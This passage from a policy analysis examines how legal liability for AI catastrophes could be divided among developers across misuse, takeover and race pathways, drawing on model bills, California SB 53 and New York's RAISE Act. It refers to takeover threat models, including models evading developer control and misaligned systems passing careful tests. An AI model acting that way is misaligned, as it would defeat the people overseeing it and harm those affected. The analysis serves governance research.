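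The reversal matters for AI because many of the people responsible for a catastrophe might be unable to pay. Suppose misuse, a takeover or a race caused $100 billion of damage, nobody could tell which, and the 20/60/20 weights applied. People and institutions other than the developers would bear 36 per cent of the responsibility, but the attackers might be dead and a government might be immune from suit. If they paid nothing and each developer paid only its own share, the victims would receive $64 billion. If the developers were jointly and severally liable and divided the missing amount in proportion to their shares, the victims would receive the full $100 billion and the leader would pay about $44 billion instead of $28 billion. If the open-weight developer were also bankrupt, the leader would pay about $65 billion.

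The leader's causal share is 28 per cent in all these cases. Parliament decided who should bear the loss when a wrongdoer couldn't pay, without settling who had caused a mesothelioma. A legislature could use expected shares to set fees before a catastrophe and still make every developer liable for all the damage afterwards.

These cases give only limited support to pathway weights, because the courts had data for estimating each defendant's share. Sales records gave a rough probability that a particular company's pills had caused an injury, and the length and intensity of a worker's exposure gave a rough measure of each employer's contribution. Within each case, the defendants had also all done the same kind of thing. A pathway weight requires comparing the probabilities of completely different kinds of injury, which neither court had to do.

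Market shares also have the advantage of being applied across many cases. A company that made a tenth of the pills probably caused about a tenth of the injuries, so if it pays a tenth of the damages in every case, it will pay roughly the right total even though it pays nearly every plaintiff the wrong amount. An AI catastrophe on the scale most researchers have in mind would probably happen at most once, so a developer that paid too much or too little would have no later cases to even out the error.

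## Apportioning responsibility without agreed probabilities

People who disagree about pathway weights may still agree on a method that doesn't need them. They could report the range of shares that different weights would produce, or assign each actor its largest share under any pathway. They could also record responsibility separately for each pathway without combining the results, or leave the shares to be settled by law. The four actors in the earlier example (a leading developer, a follower, an open-weight developer and everyone else) illustrate the first two methods.

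### Reporting a range

An overall share is a weighted average of conditional shares, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. The leader therefore bears between 15 per cent, if takeover is impossible, and 80 per cent, if takeover is certain. The open-weight developer bears between 5 and 30 per cent, and everyone else between 0 and 60 per cent. The follower bears 15 per cent whatever the weights.

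Ranges are useful because some comparisons hold for every set of weights. The leader's share is at least as large as the follower's in every pathway, so nobody who accepts the conditional shares can put the follower ahead. Other comparisons need only rough agreement on the weights. If *w* is the weight of takeover, the leader's share is 15 + 65*w* per cent. Everyone else's share is at most 60(1 − *w*) per cent, when all the remaining weight goes to structural risk. The two are equal at *w* = 0.36, so above that weight the leader bears more than everyone else, however the rest is divided between misuse and structural risk. Below *w* = 0.24 it always bears less. Two experts who put takeover at 40 and 70 per cent would therefore agree that the leader bears the most, even though they disagree about the size of its share.

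The main weakness is that the ranges are too wide for most practical purposes. A regulator cannot set a fee from a range of 15 to 80 per cent, and the ends of that range apply only if one pathway is certain, which almost nobody claims. Limiting the weights to the Delphi conversions that use only the three pathways narrows the leader's range to 29–48 per cent, the open-weight developer's to 13–20 and everyone else's to 24–39. But someone has to decide which sets of weights are reasonable enough to include, and the experts were arguing about much the same thing.

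The follower's exact figure is also less certain than it looks. If the leader's share of a takeover were 60 per cent instead of 80, and the follower's share rose by the same 20 points, the follower's range would be 15–35 per cent. A range calculated only from the weights leaves out uncertainty about these shares.

### Charging each actor for its worst pathway

A regulator that needs a single figure could take the top of each range.

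| Actor | Range | Worst-pathway charge | Scaled to 100% | Scaled within the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 15–80% | 80% | 43% | 43% |
| Follower | 15% | 15% | 8% | 15% |
| Open-weight developer | 5–30% | 30% | 16% | 16% |
| Everyone else | 0–60% | 60% | 32% | 26% |
| Total | | 185% | 100% | 100% |

Economists call a dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. In its most cautious form, a person who cannot choose between several sets of probabilities judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. A regulator taking this approach judges each actor by the weights that place the most responsibility on it. This makes sense if undercharging the actor that turns out to matter would be much worse than overcharging the others. If a fee is meant to make the leader pay for alignment testing, charging 15 per cent when the right figure is 80 could leave the danger in place,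 whereas the opposite mistake mostly costs the leader money.

The charges rely on weights that cannot all be right, since the leader's charge assumes that a takeover is certain and everyone else's assumes that the catastrophe will be structural. The regulator therefore collects 85 points too much for every 100, whichever pathway the catastrophe takes. After a takeover, the open-weight developer would have paid 25 points too much and everyone else 60. After misuse, the leader would have paid 65 points too much and everyone else 20. After a structural catastrophe, the leader would have paid 65 points too much and the open-weight developer 20. Treating the charges as refundable deposits would help if investigators could identify the pathway and an institution survived to pay the refunds.

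Scaling the charges down so that they total 100 per cent removes the excess, but it also removes the regulator's protection against undercharging, which was the reason for the method. The leader now pays 43 per cent, which may be too little. The follower pays 8 per cent, although every set of weights gives it 15.

A better way to scale is to start each actor at the bottom of its range, which accounts for 35 per cent in total, and divide the remaining 65 in proportion to the width of the ranges. The result, in the last column, keeps every actor within its range. But weights of about 43 per cent for takeover, 40 for misuse and 17 for structural risk would give the same shares, so using this method effectively sets pathway weights without asking anyone how likely the pathways are.

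Worst-pathway charges also create odd incentives. A leader that halved its contribution to misuse would face the same charge, because that charge depends only on takeover. The open-weight developer would have a strong reason to work on preventing misuse and none to work on alignment.

### Keeping a separate account for each pathway

A regulator could instead assign responsibility for each kind of danger separately. Whoever trains a system would be responsible for its alignment. Every company whose model could help an attacker, including open-weight developers and those trailing the leaders, would be responsible for that model's safeguards. The leading developers and governments would be responsible for coordination, since they are best placed to slow a race.

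This approach lets people start work without agreeing on how likely each pathway is. A company can test its systems for misalignment and block requests for help with weapons at the same time. The company also cannot make up for weak safeguards by pointing to its alignment research, as it could if a regulator looked only at one total for all pathways.

Some legal scholars already favour matching each liability rule to the type of harm it handles best, for example by borrowing from finance for deliberate misuse. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe this school of thought in *Catastrophic Liability* and side with it after comparing AI with nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity.

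Even within one account, people disagree about who should be held responsible. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies overseen by government certify developers that volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from liability under tort law (the ordinary law of civil wrongs) when customers misuse their models. Kierans and colleagues instead infer from nuclear power that AI companies should stay responsible for misuse, because a nuclear operator remains liable for harm that third parties cause if its security was inadequate.

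Under Ball's rule, a great deal of money would also depend on how a catastrophe is classified. If a criminal told an AI agent to attack one company and the agent then attacked a hospital without being told to, the developer would call the second attack misuse, while the hospital would call it misalignment.

Separate accounts make it hard to compare companies. If one company is better at alignment and coordination but worse at safeguards than another, the accounts don't determine which is more dangerous. If companies' rankings on the three accounts were unrelated, one company in a pair would be ahead on all three only a quarter of the time. A government can avoid some of these comparisons by setting a minimum standard for each account and refusing a licence to any company that fails one. It would still have to decide how strict each standard should be, and the standards would not rank the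 companies that pass.

Dividing a single safety budget depends more directly on how likely each catastrophe is. Suppose that the next $10 million could reduce either the probability of a takeover by 2 per cent of its present level or the probability of misuse by 5 per cent of its present level. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the money should go to alignment only if a takeover is more than two and a half times as likely as misuse. Any division of the budget, including an equal one, implies a view on that question. But the officials don't need to agree on an exact ratio. Those who think a takeover is three times as likely as misuse and those who think it is thirty times as likely would both fund alignment.

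### Strict liability after a catastrophe

Legislators could avoid forecasting by setting a rule now for dividing responsibility and working out the shares after a catastrophe, when investigators may know how it happened. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, takes this approach in its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that any American state could adopt.

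The bill would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove the developer was careless. A frontier developer is one that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations and controls a sufficiently capable general-purpose model. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers could not argue in their defense that the system had acted on its own.

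Liability would be joint and several among the frontier developers in the "chain of development", which includes the maker of a base model, any developer that materially enhanced it, and any developer that published its weights. A developer that paid the victims could then recover money from the others in proportion to how much each contributed to causing the harm. The bill lists three factors to consider: how far each developer's work on the model's capabilities was a proximate cause of the harm (one close enough for the law to count), how much each contributed to the way the model was deployed, and how close each one's actions were to the harm in time and function.

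Users, deployers, cloud providers and universities are exempt, as long as they are independent of the developers in the chain. The exemption covers only this bill, so a terrorist would still be liable under other laws. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the underlying model. The bill would make such contracts unenforceable.

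The best argument for this approach is that victims would not need to establish the pathway. They would have to show that a particular model caused the harm, but not whether a criminal had directed the model or it had acted against everyone's wishes. Under a negligence rule, they would also need evidence about training and testing that only the developer holds.

These shares are very different from causal contributions. In the four-actor example, the leader has 80 per cent of the responsibility for a takeover, but under the bill it would pay the full cost, because a follower that would have built a similar system is not in the chain. If an attacker used the open-weight developer's model, that developer would pay the full cost instead of 30 per cent, and the bill would let it recover money only from other developers in the chain. The three factors for dividing the cost among those developers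 have no order of priority, so a company that published a model's weights could emphasise how long ago it did so, while the company that enhanced the model could emphasise how capable the model already was.

The bill's main weakness is that it depends on the cause of a catastrophe being identifiable afterward. If the evidence is lost, or if several companies' systems interacted to cause the harm, a court might be unable to say which model was responsible. Companies that sped up a race without contributing to the model would pay nothing.

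The bill also settles by declaration whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, which courts would otherwise have to decide. American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In the test that Gabriel Weil, a law professor, applies, the activity must not be in common use and must create a highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care. He thinks frontier AI clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second may depend on the pathway. Misaligned systems can pass careful tests, so the risk of a takeover might remain after reasonable care, whereas good safeguards might remove most of the risk from an amateur trying to make a weapon.

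Other proposals would divide responsibility for the same harm differently. As introduced in February, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would exempt a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If its system seized control, a developer that met these conditions would pay nothing under that bill but would be liable for all of the harm under the Future of Life Institute's proposal. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the users of advanced AI as well as its makers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

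The Future of Life Institute itself takes a second approach in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion bill that would treat frontier models as products and authorise joint and several liability across the whole AI value chain. A developer's share of liability therefore depends on which legislature acts first, and legislators may vote according to the catastrophe pathway they have in mind.

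### Making rivals pay what the developer cannot

Victims recover little under strict liability if the liable company is bankrupt. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that no AI company could pay for a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Such a company has too little reason to be careful, because it can never lose more than it has. He proposes that when a frontier company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the other frontier companies together cover the rest.

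Each rival would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which Friedman suggests approximating with a formula based on its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue. This follows the example of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits and charges banks according to measures of their finances and risk. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter account by Friedman, gives only computing power and revenue as examples, so the formula is not settled.

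This approach would give companies a reason to watch one another, because each would lose money if a rival's system caused a disaster. They might share alignment tools, agree on safety practices or set up mutual insurance with lower premiums for careful members. Of all the approaches here, it deals most directly with a race, because every company in the race would pay for the consequences and no one would have to prove which company pressured the others.

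Suppose a regulator calculates the riskiness of each of three companies as the average of its shares of the industry's computing power, parameters and revenue. This formula doesn't depend on how the catastrophe happened.

| Company | Computing power | Parameters | AI revenue | Riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 60% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Follower | 30% | 30% | 27% | 29% |
| Open-weight developer | 10% | 20% | 3% | 11% |

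If an attacker uses the open-weight developer's model to cause $100 billion of damage and the developer can pay only $10 billion, the other two companies divide the remaining $90 billion in the ratio 60 to 29. The follower pays about $29 billion and the leader about $61 billion, which is most of the total cost, although the leader's system played no part in the attack.

Friedman's inputs also favour some pathways. Computing power and parameters are rough measures of capability, which matters most for takeover. Revenue partly measures how much people depend on a company's systems, which matters for a gradual loss of control. None of the three measures the danger of publishing a model's weights, and a company that gives its models away will have little revenue from them. The formula would probably understate the riskiness of the open-weight developer, whose largest contribution is to misuse.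 A regulator could add a term for published weights, but deciding its size relative to the others would bring back the dispute about how much each pathway should count.

Companies might take more risks if they expected rivals to share the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is that rivals should pay nothing until the responsible company has exhausted its own resources. He notes that this could bankrupt a company close to an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its staff and assets. Rivals could instead start paying above a fixed sum, or make their payments as loans that the responsible company must repay. He adds that the present system may also encourage risk-taking, but with the public bearing the cost. Under his proposal rivals would bear it, which would give them a reason to object to reckless behaviour.

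Friedman's proposal applies only after a court holds one company liable, and he takes no position on the rules for doing so. He accepts that his proposal would have little effect if courts rarely found companies liable. This is a serious limitation for gradual loss of control, where it may be impossible to find a company that caused the harm. For other catastrophes, the model bill could supply the liability rules. The open-weight developer in the example would be strictly liable for the whole $100 billion, and its rivals would pay what it could not.

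### Catastrophes that no court could handle

Spreading the cost across the industry could still leave most of a $16 trillion loss uncovered. A company that could pay $500 billion would bear about 3 per cent of it, and an industry that could pay $3 trillion would bear about 19 per cent. Kierans and colleagues note that the worst harms from AI, like those from nuclear power, could exceed any industry's ability to compensate. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for a nuclear accident to the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims are paid quickly, but the damage can exceed the limit.

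After extinction or a permanent loss of human control, there would be nobody to sue and perhaps no court. A company that expects either to succeed or to end humanity has no reason to fear a judgment. Liability would therefore deter only the catastrophes that courts could survive, which changes the shares. With weights of 20 per cent for takeover, 60 for misuse and 20 for structural risk, the leader bears 28 per cent. If no court would survive a takeover, and courts divided damages from the other pathways according to the conditional shares, the leader would expect to pay 15 per cent of all damages collected.

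Courts could try to correct this by awarding extra damages in smaller cases that came close to something worse. The podcast page for The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* mentions a proposal by Weil involving punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's losses. But a court could not set an amount that reflected the larger disaster without estimating how likely that disaster had been, and liability was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

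Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that tort liability is inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some important respects "actively perverse". He wants government institutions or neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce risks beforehand.

Regulating beforehand also means deciding who will pay. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* charges large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law, but does not specify what the shares are proportional to. Almost any sensible formula will do for small administrative costs, but a fund large enough to compensate the victims of a catastrophe would need a better one.

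### What California and New York count as a catastrophic risk

Lawmakers who regulate beforehand must define the catastrophes they are worried about, and the definition can exclude a pathway altogether. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's activities will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which a frontier model does at least one of three things:

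- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the act will take effect on 1 January 2027.

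Help with weapons is misuse, and evading control is the start of a takeover. A crime that an AI system commits without supervision could be either, depending on whether someone told the system to commit it. None of these three categories is a structural risk. The California legislature's findings describe the danger in similar terms, as "malicious uses and malfunctions".

The definition also excludes some misuse. The law covers a cyberattack only if the system acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack by a hacker who closely supervises an AI agent might not count, even if the agent does most of the work. For the same reason, the law probably wouldn't cover a coup in which the head of an AI company personally directed an obedient system. Both laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government.

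One exclusion in the law is a limited version of the marginal-risk argument. A developer does not have to count the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A textbook would be such a source. When several models could all give an attacker the same help, the law therefore treats each of them as a source of catastrophic risk, whereas a but-for test would assign no responsibility to any of their developers.

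The model bill adds up the deaths that one developer's models cause over twelve months, and doesn't require them to occur in a single incident.

| Case | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses expert-level help from a frontier model to make a pathogen that kills 200 people | Covered | Covered |
| A frontier model evades its developer's control and causes $2 billion of property damage | Covered | Covered |
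| One developer's models kill ten people in each of twelve separate incidents in a year | Not covered | Covered |
| Five developers' models each kill 60 people in separate small incidents in a year | Not covered | Not covered |
| People gradually lose control of the economy, without mass deaths or property damage | Not covered | Not covered |

The single-incident requirement excludes most structural harm, but removing it would not be enough to bring all of that harm under the law. In Critch and Russell's story of automated companies that slowly stop serving people, the systems do what their owners bought them to do, and none helps to make a weapon, commits an unsupervised crime or escapes control. The law's list of behaviours would therefore exclude this case even if the law counted harm over a decade. A crash like that of 2010 would face another obstacle in New York, where a loss in share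 value does not count as damage to property.

Competition falls under the definition when it makes another pathway more likely. If a company cuts its testing short to keep up with rivals and its system then evades control, the company's conduct has contributed to a single incident of a kind the definition lists. The definition would cover part of the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. The law might count the triggering event, such as the release of a pathogen, but not the years of smaller harms that left society unable to recover.

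This may be a reasonable choice for laws that mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, since structural harm has no single responsible company that could report it. But the choice also affects who has duties. In both states, the heaviest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which suits a danger that comes from the most capable systems. California's legislators acknowledge in their findings that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

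Neither law divides responsibility for an actual catastrophe. Victims cannot sue under New York's act, which also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. A developer could use that clause to blame an attacker, a rival or the AI race.

New York legislators have since proposed a stricter version. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, the bill would also cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on their models within three years. Developers would have to undergo a yearly outside audit and report every quarter on research done by AI systems. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) adds that the bill could limit companies' computing resources. Those reports and limits would bear on the speed of AI development, so they come closer to the structural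 pathway than anything in the current law.

Federal proposals mostly follow California's approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) repeats SB 53's exclusions but treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas California requires it to have caused death or injury. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The draft would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk above California's thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage, and the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even a dangerous race between companies would not be enough on its own.
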